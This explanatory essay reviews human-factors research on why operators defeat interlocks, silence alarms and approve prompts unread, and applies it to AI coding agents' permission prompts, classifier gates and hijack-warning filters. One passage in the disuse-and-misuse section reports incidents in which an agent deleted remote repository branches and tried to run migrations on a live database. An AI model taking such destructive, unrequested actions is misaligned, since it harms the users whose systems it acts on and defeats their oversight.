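# Why operators bypass or disable automated safety layers, and whether operators of AI systems do the same

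## Safety layers and the ways operators get round them

A machinist setting up a computer-controlled lathe wants to watch the tool approach the metal, but the machine will not run with its guard door open. So the machinist defeats the interlock, the switch that stops the machine when the door opens, and sets up the lathe with the door open. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a study for Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found that managers, supervisors and machine operatives all considered this the norm. The sample was small and may not represent British engineering.

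Engineers, psychologists and accident investigators have written about operators bypassing safety layers since at least the early 1980s, and have found it on railways and in process plants as well as in workshops. Software is the newest place to look for it. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. Its guards are usually some mixture of permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it; a classifier gate, a second model that allows or blocks each action in the person's place; and a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach.

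### What a safety layer does

An operator is a person or organisation that runs an automated system and can change its settings, such as a pilot, machinist, trader or software developer. The definition includes organisations because the worker at the machine often doesn't make the decision to bypass a safety layer. In 2015 a machine in Illinois caught a machinist's hand and pulled him in, badly injuring his arm. US federal inspectors found that his employer had bypassed the safety devices so the machine could run with its door open, according to ISHN's *Machine guarding bypassed; severe injury follows* (2015).

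A safety layer is a part of a system that warns of, blocks or limits dangerous actions and is separate from the part that does the work. Layers differ in how much they leave to the operator. Some only warn, like the whistle in a locomotive cab that repeats what the signal lights show. Others ask for approval and hold the action until someone answers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a manual-approval mode in which its coding agent, Claude Code, does this before it runs a command or modifies a file. Interlocks block dangerous actions, and the trade magazine Machine Design gives the doors of computer-controlled machine tools and the gates of punch presses as typical places to find them. Other layers let the system run but limit what it can do. In a British prosecution described by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, a machine flung out pieces of metal. With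 its guards in place, it could have turned at no more than 50 revolutions per minute, which is too slow to fling them out.

One product can combine several of these. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts, uses a filter to scan incoming web pages and files. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the filter attaches a warning. This warning goes to the agent rather than the person, which has no real parallel in a locomotive. A separate classifier blocks actions that it rates as dangerous.

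### From ignoring to switching off

A bypass is any act by which an operator makes a safety layer ineffective. The usual workshop sense is narrower. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, the engineer Tomei (2012) uses "defeated" for devices that someone has altered so that they no longer work. The broader definition also covers an operator who approves a warning without reading it, who has altered nothing but is just as unprotected for the moment.

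Operators can bypass a safety layer by ignoring it, approving its requests without reading them, silencing it, choosing a mode that lacks it, or switching it off, in order from mildest to most complete. The options depend on the layer. Anyone can ignore a warning and carry on. A permission prompt is harder to ignore because the work waits for an answer, so the easy way past it is to say yes. An interlock can't be ignored and doesn't ask for approval, so a machinist who wants the door open has to switch it off.

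Approving prompts without reading them is the hardest of the five to see from outside. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. Anthropic also acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. Someone who read them carefully would therefore have approved nearly all of them too.

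Silencing an alarm can have a longer effect than ignoring it, because the alarm stays quiet for the next crew too. After a Conrail locomotive ran past signals into the path of an Amtrak passenger train in January 1987, federal investigators found tape over the warning whistle in the lead Conrail cab, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987). Some engineers said that crews muffled the whistle because it annoyed them. The engineer who had been driving denied taping it. If he was telling the truth, he was driving with a whistle that someone else had taped. Silencing can also become a habit. According to *Alarm Management Strategies on Ships Bridges and Railway Control Rooms*, operators who routinely suppress trivial alarms may suppress a critical one by accident if the alarms sound alike.

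Choosing a mode without the protection differs from the other methods in that the manufacturer supplies the mode. Programmers use the term auto-approve for a setting that lets an agent act without asking the person, and full auto-approve covers every action. Claude Code has a full version, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. A developer who selects it may not be breaking any rule. By contrast, SafeWork SA, South Australia's workplace-safety regulator, treats disabling a machine tool's safety features as a significant breach of the law.

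The scale ranks how much of the protection is left, not how dangerous the result is. Ignoring one alarm can kill someone, while disconnecting an interlock on an idle machine harms nobody.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the research on this behaviour takes its terms from *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review in which Parasuraman and Riley divided people's interactions with automation into four categories. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to engage or disengage automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that the operator monitors it poorly or lets it bias a decision. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers, rather than operators, automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. According to the review, abuse can later promote both misuse and disuse.

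In an apparent example, Tomei reports that clients called him in at least twice to review machines that had become unusable because of their protective devices. When an operator defeats such a device, it technically counts as disuse, but the problem began with whoever installed it.

One act can also be both disuse and misuse, because the safety layer and the system it guards are both automation. A developer who lets an agent run with every prompt turned off is disusing the prompts. The developer is also relying on the agent to do nothing harmful, which is misuse if the agent is not dependable enough for that. There is some evidence that agents are not always dependable enough. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agent overstepped, including one where it deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and another where it tried to run migrations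 against a live database. The misuse label fits the machinist less well, because a machinist working without the interlock relies mainly on hands and eyes, and hardly at all on the lathe.

"Disuse" and "misuse" are also judgments that an observer can make too early, because disengaging automation is often the right thing to do. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) paraphrases a remark from conversations with managers who train airline pilots, that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off."

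Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as the common cause of disuse. A false alarm is a warning or a block when the hazard is absent. A nuisance alarm is correct by its own rule but gives the operator no useful information in the situation, like a door alarm that sounds while a technician is deliberately holding the door open. They argue that false alarms multiply because designers trade them off against missed hazards without considering how rare the hazard is. Suppose a detector catches 99 hazards out of 100 and sounds falsely in only one safe moment out of 100. If the hazard is present in one moment out of 10,000, only about one alarm in a hundred is true. This share of true alarms, called the positive predictive value, is low even though the detector is good.

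Researchers separately measure two ways an operator can respond to such a device. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in this narrow sense, means not acting while it is silent. According to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, undue compliance leads people to act on a wrong alarm, and undue reliance leads them to miss a hazard that set off no alarm. Someone who has stopped responding to a smoke detector may still take its silence as proof that nothing is burning.

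### Three motives and one log entry

People who bypass a layer may do so because they distrust it, because its interruptions have worn them out, or because they trust the system it guards and see no need for the layer. Each group would need something different to change their minds. A more accurate detector should persuade people who distrust the old one. It may do little for people who are worn out, since a true alarm interrupts as much as a false one and they need fewer stops. Neither improvement will persuade people who trust the guarded system, who would need to see it fail. The machinist belongs roughly in the second group, because the interlock gets in the way during set-up even though it works perfectly.

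A person can distrust a safety layer and still trust the machine it belongs to. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research on trust, uses the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the parts and modes of a system. A developer with high functional specificity can think the AI agent excellent and its warnings worthless. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (here a person or a machine) will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They define distrust as trust that falls short of what the automation can do, which may lead to disuse, and overtrust as trust that exceeds it, which may lead to misuse.

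Alberdi and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator can trust an aid and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Operators can also rely on an aid they distrust. Alberdi and colleagues draw on a case study of breast-cancer screening, in which clinicians read X-ray images using a program that marks suspicious areas. The program reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. The harmful effects resembled those usually attributed to over-reliance, yet they could occur even when readers reported mistrusting the tool. One explanation that Alberdi and colleagues take from earlier research is that workload may lead people to depend on a tool they know is unreliable, so that they can save their attention for something else.

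A log of settings cannot separate the three motives. Anthropic can count the sessions that start with prompts bypassed, but the count doesn't distinguish between a developer who finds the prompts useless, one who is sick of them and one who has never seen the agent do harm. For milder forms of bypass, the log may be misleading, because it records a prompt approved unread as an ordinary approval. Finding the motive takes an interview, or an experiment that changes one thing at a time, for instance by making the alarms more accurate without making them rarer.

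### Surprise and mode confusion

Operators with no settled view of the automation sometimes override it because it is doing something they cannot explain. In an automation surprise, the automation does, or fails to do, something that its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. One example in Woods and Sarter is an aircraft that flies past the point where it should have begun its descent. Crews generally noticed such a mismatch when the aircraft behaved unexpectedly, rather than from their displays, and this could leave little time to recover. In their evidence, surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew did not fully understand it, and feedback about its present and future behaviour was weak.

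Automation can surprise operators through mode confusion, when they believe the system is in one mode but it is in another. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident from Degani's own driving. In slow traffic on a wet night, he set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the road cleared, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was engaged. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot and the car slowed. Just below 40, the cruise control cut in with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty. The dashboard switches were in the same position whether the cruise control was only switched on or was also set to hold a speed, so even a driver who fully understood the system could not have told which state it was in without remembering what he had done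 earlier.

A pilot wondering how to stop the machine from doing something (a question Woods and Sarter heard from crews) may override a protection that is working as designed. An operator who has mistaken the mode may also be running without a protection they believe is active, even though nobody decided to disable it.

### Without warning

Operators can bypass a safety layer "without warning" in the sense that the change is abrupt. Lee and See point out that reliance on automation is often a matter of degree, but a switch is either on or off. An operator may lose patience gradually over months, then remove all the protection in the second it takes to select another mode. A supervisor who watches only the setting will see no decline beforehand.

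Getting round a safety layer can also mean bypassing it without telling anyone. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the work automation leaves to people, mentions a plant where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. This is one anecdote, and the operators turned off the control system, not a safety layer. Bainbridge relates their behaviour to their skill and standing at work, which is a different explanation from weariness or distrust.

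Bypasses that go unreported may still be well known on the shop floor. The British managers who called defeated interlocks the norm evidently knew about them, the Liechtenstein National Administration's *Manipulating protective devices* warns of supervisors who tolerate the practice, and German machinery surveys have tried to measure it. The machine's designer and the regulator may not know, and they often hear of a bypass only after an injury. Investigators found the tape on the Conrail whistle after the collision. In South Australia, SafeWork SA found an overridden interlock after a worker was trapped in the machine and suffered broken ribs. These cases show that a bypass can precede an injury, but they are a poor guide to how common bypassing is, because they leave out the machines that have hurt nobody.

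## Theories of why a competent operator switches a protection off

A machinist who defeats an interlock usually knows what it is for. There are at least four explanations for why an operator would switch off a protection they understand. Nearly all of its alarms may be false because the hazard is rare. Its interruptions may be worse for the operator than the harm it prevents. The operator may have come to trust it less than their own ability to manage without it. Or the whole workplace may have gradually stopped using it, so that nobody remembers deciding to. Several of these explanations can apply to the same person at once, but they lead to different predictions.

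### Rare hazards

The positive predictive value of an alarm, its share of true soundings, depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of operations in which the hazard is present, d the share of hazards that the detector catches, and f the share of safe operations in which it sounds anyway. Then:

PPV = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The fraction is the number of true alarms divided by the total number of alarms. If a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 operations, a million operations include 100 hazards, and a detector with a 99% detection rate catches 99 of them. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe operations. The operator therefore hears 10,098 alarms, of which 99, or 1 in 102, are true.

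Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter.

| Hazard present in | Hazards caught | Safe operations with a false alarm | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 1 in 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 1 in 201 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1% | 1 in 1,011 |
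| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 1 in 2 |

Even a perfect detection rate barely raises the share of alarms that are true. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises it about as much as if the hazard were ten times more common. For half the alarms to be true, false alarms must be about as rare as the hazard itself. If the hazard occurs once in 10,000 operations, the system can raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 operations, which is a very strict requirement.

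A designer can often reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive. Suppose a less sensitive setting catches 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of safe operations. One alarm in 12 is then true, but the detector misses ten hazards in 100 instead of one. Parasuraman and Riley accuse designers of misjudging this trade-off.

By the same formula, making the guarded system safer makes its alarm look less reliable to the people who have to answer it. If better maintenance makes the hazard ten times rarer and the detector stays the same, the share of true alarms falls from 1 in 102 to 1 in 1,011.

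Operators see only a series of alarms, most of them false, and not the values of p, d and f. If 1 alarm in 102 is true, about 37% of operators who conscientiously answer a hundred alarms will never meet a true one, and they could reasonably conclude that the alarm doesn't work. Their motive for switching it off is distrust learned from experience.

If people bypass alarms because too many of them are false, operators should bypass the same detector more often at sites where the hazard is rarer. Cutting false alarms should lead operators to use the detector again, but they should not notice if its detection rate rises from 99% to 100%.

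The explanation leaves out what the operator stands to lose. An alarm that is nearly always false can still be very informative. Before it sounds, the chance of a hazard is 1 in 10,000, and afterwards it is 1 in 102, about 98 times higher. If each check takes a minute, the operator spends 102 minutes for every hazard found. That time is worth spending to prevent a crushed hand but not a spoiled sheet of paper. The formula gives the share of alarms that are true, which isn't enough to decide whether an operator should ignore them.

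It also treats every operation as equally risky. Experienced operators often know when trouble is likely, and the share of alarms that are true may be far higher at those times than on average. An operator who ignores an alarm on quiet days but responds to it during a start-up may be using it well.

Some protections also produce almost no false alarms. A lathe's door interlock stops the machine only when it should, so anyone who defeats it must have a reason other than false alarms.

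### Paying now for a harm that may never come

In *Theory of Safety-Related Violations of System Barriers*, Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa (2002) treat bypassing a protection, which they call "barrier crossing", as a choice based on its consequences. The operator weighs the immediate cost of getting past the barrier, the immediate benefit of having done so, and a possible deficit, which is the harm that may follow with the barrier gone. Their barriers include written procedures and protective gloves as well as devices.

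The effort of bypassing a barrier depends mostly on whether it is physically part of the machine. Getting past a guard or an interlock means altering the machine, while ignoring a sign or a procedure takes almost no effort. Polet and colleagues report that workers in the field ignore signs and procedures more often than they bypass physical barriers. Approving a permission prompt unread would take about as little effort, since it needs only a keystroke. But a physical guard also hampers the work more than a sign does, so operators gain more by removing it. Making a barrier more obstructive therefore increases both the effort of bypassing it and the benefit of doing so.

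Their example is washing a roll on an industrial printing press. The operator is supposed to wear rubber gloves, press the emergency stop, clean the part of the roll within reach, release the stop, turn the roll a little and start again. The quickest shortcut they describe is to clean the roll barehanded while it turns. This saves 90 seconds, or 57% of the time, and gets the roll equally clean, but the operator risks touching the solvent, being sprayed with it, and having fingers trapped or a hand crushed.

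The formal version compares how severe the operator's situation is under the shortcut and under the prescribed procedure at each moment, where severity covers workload as well as danger. Call the difference D. While D is negative, the shortcut is easier and counts as a benefit. While D is positive but below a limit T, which marks what the operator can accept, it counts as a cost. Above T it is a deficit. The operator's utility then combines three totals:

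U = F(total cost while crossing, total benefit afterwards, total deficit afterwards)

Polet and colleagues don't say what F is, and without weights for the three totals, the theory can't predict what a particular operator will do. They do rate the probability of crossing as high or low for each of the eight combinations of high and low benefit, cost and deficit, and the rating matches the level of benefit in every case. But the ratings are their own judgement, and in three of the four high-benefit cases they considered the outcome undetermined and assumed the worst, so the pattern doesn't establish that benefit decides the outcome.

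In later work, *Human Behaviour Analysis of Barrier Deviations Using a Benefit-Cost-Deficit Model*, Polet, Vanderhaegen and Millot (2009) let people on a railway simulator choose whether to deactivate barriers, and concluded that productivity, workload and quality influenced the choice as well as safety. *Using the BCD model for risk analysis* adds other influences on the operator, such as how the system is organised.

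The cost-benefit account helps explain why people stop tolerating a protection and remove it. An interruption takes time whenever it occurs, while a permanent bypass may take time only once. Suppose it takes ten minutes to disable a guard that adds 90 seconds to each cleaning. Someone who cleans the machine once would lose time by disabling the guard. Someone who cleans it every day would recover the ten minutes by the seventh cleaning and save time on each one after that, until there is an accident. So the heaviest users of a machine should be the most likely to disable its protections, even if they understand the danger best.

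In their 2002 theory, Polet and colleagues also allow that some operators cross a barrier out of a desire to triumph over the automation, which has little to do with saving time. They include this motive in the same weighing of consequences, but it fits better with Bainbridge's night-shift operators, who switched to manual control when no managers were around.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made a similar argument about computer security and quantified it. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users are right to reject security advice, because following it takes everyone a little effort every day, while the attacks it guards against harm a few people once. He used this to explain why people choose weak passwords, don't check web addresses for signs of fraud, and click past certificate errors, the browser warnings that appear when a site fails an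 identity check. The usual explanation was that users are lazy or need educating.

He gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. That averages six minutes a year per user, so even a perfectly effective precaution wastes more time than it saves if it takes more than 0.98 seconds a day. He made the same calculation for PayPal, whose actual fraud losses he put at $8.8 million a year among 70 million active users. That is about 13 cents per user, or roughly a minute's work at the US minimum wage, so following all of PayPal's password advice would have to take each user no more than about a minute a year to be worthwhile.

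Much of the loss doesn't fall on the user anyway. Herley found that US banks generally refunded stolen money, and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if they reported the loss within two days. Ignoring the advice could therefore be sensible for the user but bad for everyone else. Herley makes a stronger claim by comparing the whole population's effort with its total losses. An hour a year from each of 180 million American internet users, valued at twice the minimum wage, comes to $2.6 billion, and he argues that the attacks he examined cost far less.

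Two of his other points relate to different motives for bypassing, distrust and something close to weariness. As far as he could determine, every certificate error that users saw was a false alarm, so their distrust was justified. He also describes users as having limited effort to give to security, yet the US government's computer-emergency team offered them 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text. Once users reach their limit, they can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one. This implies a testable prediction that adding a sound, useful warning to a system should make operators neglect the warnings it already has.

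How widely Herley's conclusion applies depends on the size of the harm. If the yearly risk stays at 1% but the harm is a disabling injury, valued arbitrarily at 10,000 hours, rather than ten hours of clearing up, the break-even point rises from about one second a day to about 16 minutes. Most machine guards would take up much less time than that. Removing a guard can therefore be a mistake by the same calculation that justifies ignoring a certificate warning.

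Who bears the harm also varies. The bank customer saves time, and the bank covers most of the loss. At the printing press, the employer gets the extra production, and the operator risks a hand injury. A purely self-interested operator should be more careful than the bank customer, unless the employer passes on some of the gain through bonuses or praise, or by not complaining about the pace. This may be why the model eventually had to include organisational factors.

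A more serious problem is that the theory defines cost, benefit and deficit as the operator perceives them. If a worker removes a guard, one can always say that the worker thought the benefit large or the danger small, and one can say the reverse if the worker leaves it on. The theory is testable only if someone measures those perceptions before the worker chooses. It also does little to explain why an operator may tolerate a protection for months and then turn it off one day, even though its costs and benefits haven't changed.

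### Trust, self-confidence and a threshold

The psychologists Lee and Moray proposed in the early 1990s that people use automatic control when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) summarises the findings that trust declined gradually after a fault and also recovered gradually. Operators seldom mixed automatic and manual control. They tended to use one or the other entirely, and their choice depended partly on what they had been doing before and on individual bias.

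Gao and Lee turned this into a mathematical model by adapting decision field theory, in which a person's preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to produce a decision. Their main equation is:

P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n − 1) + s × [A(n) − M(n)] + ε(n)

P(n) is the operator's preference for automatic over manual control at step n, defined as trust minus self-confidence. A(n) is how capable the operator believes the automation to be, and M(n) is the same for manual control. The weight of new information, s, ranges from 0 to 1. When s is small, the operator's preference changes slowly, and when s = 1, the past has no effect. ε(n) is random variation.

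The decision rule uses a threshold, θ. An operator on automatic control changes to manual when P falls below −θ and changes back when P rises above θ. Between those two values, the operator stays in the current mode.

For example, suppose an operator starts with a preference of 0.30 in favour of the automation, and the automation's apparent advantage over manual control then shrinks by 0.1 at each step. This example uses s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, values that Gao and Lee used, and omits the random term.

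| Step | Believed advantage of automation, A − M | Preference, P | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.09 | Automatic |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.01 | Automatic |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 6 | −0.3 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 7 | −0.4 | −0.30 | Manual |

At step 7, for example, the new preference is half of −0.20 plus half of −0.4, which is −0.30 and below the threshold. The evidence gets worse by the same amount at each step, but the operator changes nothing for six steps and then switches completely to manual control at step 7, despite having believed it to be better since step 4.

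The operator is just as slow to return to automatic control. If the automation's believed advantage now rises by 0.1 per step, it becomes positive at step 12. The operator thinks the automation is slightly better from then on, but leaves it off until step 15.

That assumes the operator can see how the automation is performing while it is off. Gao and Lee distinguish this kind of automation from the kind that people can judge only by using it. An air traffic controller can watch how a radar performs without acting on it, but someone using a photocopier has to run its automatic sorter to see how well it sorts. In their model, when performance is hidden, the operator's belief about the automation can only move back towards its starting point. If it covers a fiftieth of the remaining distance at each step, and the belief about manual control doesn't change, the operator in the table would need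 about 157 steps to return to the automation instead of eight. With the random term restored, chance fluctuations would bring some operators back much sooner, but the difference is large enough to matter.

If this holds for safety layers, switching one off would have a more lasting effect than ignoring it. An operator who ignores a flashing warning can still notice that it has become more accurate, but one who has disconnected it cannot. Even after an engineer repairs the detector, operators may leave it off.

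To test the model, Gao and Lee compared it with an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Faults of increasing size affected either the automatic or the manual control. Participants mostly stayed in one mode for a whole trial. The model accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions, and much of this fit depended on the threshold. In one condition, setting the threshold to zero cut the fit to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching between modes, and setting it to about 0.7 cut the fit to 4%, because they never switched.

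In the simulations, the chance that an operator uses the automation rises steeply with the difference between trust and self-confidence. According to the function Gao and Lee fitted to the results, the chance is about 88% when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.3, and about 25% when self-confidence exceeds trust by the same amount.

This is decent support, but Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for those that fitted the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit isn't a sufficient test and that data from other tasks are needed. They also reduce the automation's capability to a single number, which would be hard to estimate for a complex system.

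The all-or-nothing pattern may come partly from laboratory experiments, which often give people only an on-off switch. On parts of Britain's railway, an automated system sets train routes, and signallers can overrule it on one section of track without turning it off entirely. They rarely turn it off, but often make small interventions. A threshold may still govern each intervention, but there would be no visible, sudden collapse in reliance.

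A bigger problem is that the automation in the pasteurisation plant did the work, so turning it off gave operators more to do, whereas turning off a protection usually leaves them with less. The sensible comparison for a safety layer is therefore between trust in the layer and confidence in managing without it, rather than between automatic and manual control. That confidence rests partly on trust in the guarded system. A machinist who trusts their own careful hands might leave the guard open, and someone else might drop a protection because the machine has always worked properly. The equation treats these two people identically, although a demonstration that the machine can fail should reduce only the second person's confidence. It's plausible that preference builds up to a threshold in both cases, but the pasteurisation data can't confirm it.

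### Drift

The theories so far concern an individual's decision. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997) instead examines how the ordinary working practices of whole organisations change over time.

Jens Rasmussen pictured work as taking place in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the business fails economically, beyond the second the workload is more than people can bear, and beyond the third accidents happen. Inside the space, people experiment with how to do the job. Managers push them away from economic failure, and they move away from excessive effort of their own accord. Both movements tend to carry the work towards accidents. This is hard to resist because a missed deadline or an exhausting shift is obvious the same day, while the boundary of safe work is usually invisible until someone crosses it.

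When operators bypass a protection without incident, the bypass becomes normal practice and the next one goes further. For example, a press operator in a hurry might wash a roll without gloves and come to no harm. After a few weeks the whole crew washes rolls this way, and an operator in a hurry has to skip something else. Polet and colleagues describe part of this process when they distinguish the working conditions that a designer foresaw from those that users come to accept over time. The emergency stop may prevent an injury that the gloves would also have prevented, so removing one protection has no visible effect while others remain. The crew concludes that the gloves were unnecessary, and may later conclude the same about the stop.

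A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If a shortcut causes an accident once in 10,000 times, a worker has about a 90% chance of taking it a thousand times without an accident. If the shortcut is ten times as dangerous, the chance is still about 37%. A veteran who has taken a shortcut a thousand times without an accident therefore can't tell from that record alone which risk he has been running. Among fifty workers who each took it a thousand times, an employer would expect about five accidents in total at the lower risk and about fifty at the higher. The employer could therefore tell the two risks apart, but only if workers reported their bypasses.

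Operators in a drifting workplace may trust the guarded system because it has never hurt anyone, or they may not think about the matter at all. They needn't dislike the protection or find it tiring. Pressure should speed up the drift, a long period without accidents should encourage it, and an accident should reverse it for a time.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulates this process and reproduces both the drift under pressure for better performance and the habit of working very close to the margin. The simulation is a useful check that the verbal account is consistent, but it starts from Rasmussen's own assumptions, so it is not independent evidence that real workplaces behave this way.

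Strong evidence for this theory is hard to get because drift is so easy to find after an accident. Rasmussen held that people never follow rules to the letter, and that "human error" is largely an artefact of measuring work against an idealised description of the task. If he was right, an investigator who compares any workplace with its rule book will find departures, even where nothing has ever gone wrong, so finding them after an accident proves little. The theory also doesn't specify how fast drift happens, or explain well why some workplaces hold steady for decades or become stricter. To test it convincingly, researchers would have to follow the same workplaces for years and count bypasses before anyone knew which would have an accident.

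### Observations that would tell them apart

Counting disabled protections can't show which of the four explanations is right, just as a log of settings can't show which of the three motives an operator had. Telling the explanations apart requires a change that would have an effect under one explanation but not under another.

Shortening the interruption is probably the cleanest test of the cost-benefit account. Suppose answering an alarm takes ten seconds instead of two minutes, while the alarm is right exactly as often as before. Its predictive value is unchanged, so operators have no new reason to trust it. If they then stop bypassing it, they had been doing so because answering it took too long.

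The opposite change is to make more of the alarms true without making them fewer or quicker to answer. If operators then bypassed them less, that would suggest that false alarms had caused the bypassing. But an operator who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of responding should also pay more attention to an alarm that is more often right, at least if the operator is the one who gets hurt. The test works better where somebody else bears the harm, because a self-interested operator then has little reason to change, while one who had simply stopped believing the alarm still does.

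The threshold model predicts that operators will be slow to change the setting after they change their minds. Researchers could test this by regularly asking operators how good the protection is and how well they could manage without it. If operators leave it on for some time after they come to think they'd be better off without it, and leave it off for some time after they change their minds again, something like a threshold is at work. Under a plain cost-benefit account, the setting should follow the operator's current opinion, apart from any effort that switching takes. A delay between an improvement in the detector and the operator's response wouldn't be enough to show a threshold, since anyone who learns from experience takes a while to notice the improvement.

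Drift should be most visible in people who have no history with the protection. A newcomer who has never heard a false alarm or lost time to the guard, but disables it in the first week because the crew does, has learned a norm. When operators move to a stricter crew, those who bypassed the guard mainly because of their own experience should keep doing so, while those who were following their old crew should stop. Bypassing that continued after engineers had fixed the original nuisance, among people who could no longer say what it was, would also point to drift.

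Researchers would need to ask separately about the first bypass and the latest one. An operator may have disconnected an alarm years ago because it was always wrong, and leave it disconnected today because everyone else does. A better detector might have prevented the first decision, but may not be enough to get the operator to reconnect the alarm now.

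## Experiments with unreliable alarms and automated aids

People neglect an alarm more when it is less reliable, as expected if false alarms drive them to bypass safety layers, but most neglect it only in part. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a mentally demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered all of them or none.

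Matching makes little sense if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Suppose a quarter of the alarms are true. Someone who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 75 times in 100. Someone who answers a random quarter of them is right only about 62 times, and still ignores three out of four true alarms. If missing a hazard does enough harm compared with answering a false alarm, the best policy is to answer every alarm. Otherwise it is to answer none, and answering a quarter is never the best choice. The students may have thought they could pick out the true alarms, since the alarms also varied in colour, sound and apparent urgency.

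*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* found that people match probabilities, choosing each outcome about as often as it occurs, even when money is at stake and there is no pattern to exploit. After reading a description of the strategy of always choosing the likelier outcome, many of those who had matched rated it as better. Matching therefore looks more like a first impulse than a considered policy.

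In the earlier calculation, one alarm in 102 was true. If people matched their response rate to that, they would answer about one alarm in 102. A detector that catches 99 hazards in 100 would then protect them from about one of those 100. This is an extrapolation, because Bliss and colleagues tested no alarms that were true less than 25% of the time, but it suggests that an operator could lose nearly all of a layer's protection while leaving it switched on.

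Repeated false alarms also tended to slow people's responses in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), which measured how a warning's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, affects response time. According to Getty and colleagues, warnings in actual use often have a low predictive value.

### Alarms and silences

Joachim Meyer argued that operators need two separate kinds of trust because they have to interpret an alarm's silence as well as its sound. Compliance, which means acting on an alarm, should depend only on the share of alarms that are true. Reliance, which means not intervening while the alarm is silent, should depend only on the share of silences that are safe (the negative predictive value). The hazards a device misses have no bearing on whether an alarm that has sounded is true.

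In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people's compliance with an aid is independent of their reliance on it. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge was made hard to read, and its safe range changed on every trial. One group worked without help. Each of the other three had an aid that gave spoken alerts. One group's aid was perfect, another's was prone to false alarms and the third's was prone to misses. The gauge left its safe range in half of the trials, and the researchers told the students beforehand which kind of error to expect.

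| Group | Alerts in 80 trials | True alerts | Failures the aid missed | Detection score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | none | none | none | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 72 | 40 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 | 8 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score measures how well students distinguished failures from safe readings. On both measures, students with the aid prone to false alarms did worse than students with no aid. Even when an alert was true, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid was prone to misses.

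These students agreed with 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones. If they had answered at random to match the aid's reliability, they would have agreed with 56% of each. Dixon and colleagues infer from the slow responses that the students checked the gauge before agreeing. When operators can check an alert, false alarms may slow them down more than they cause them to miss hazards, at least as long as they keep checking.

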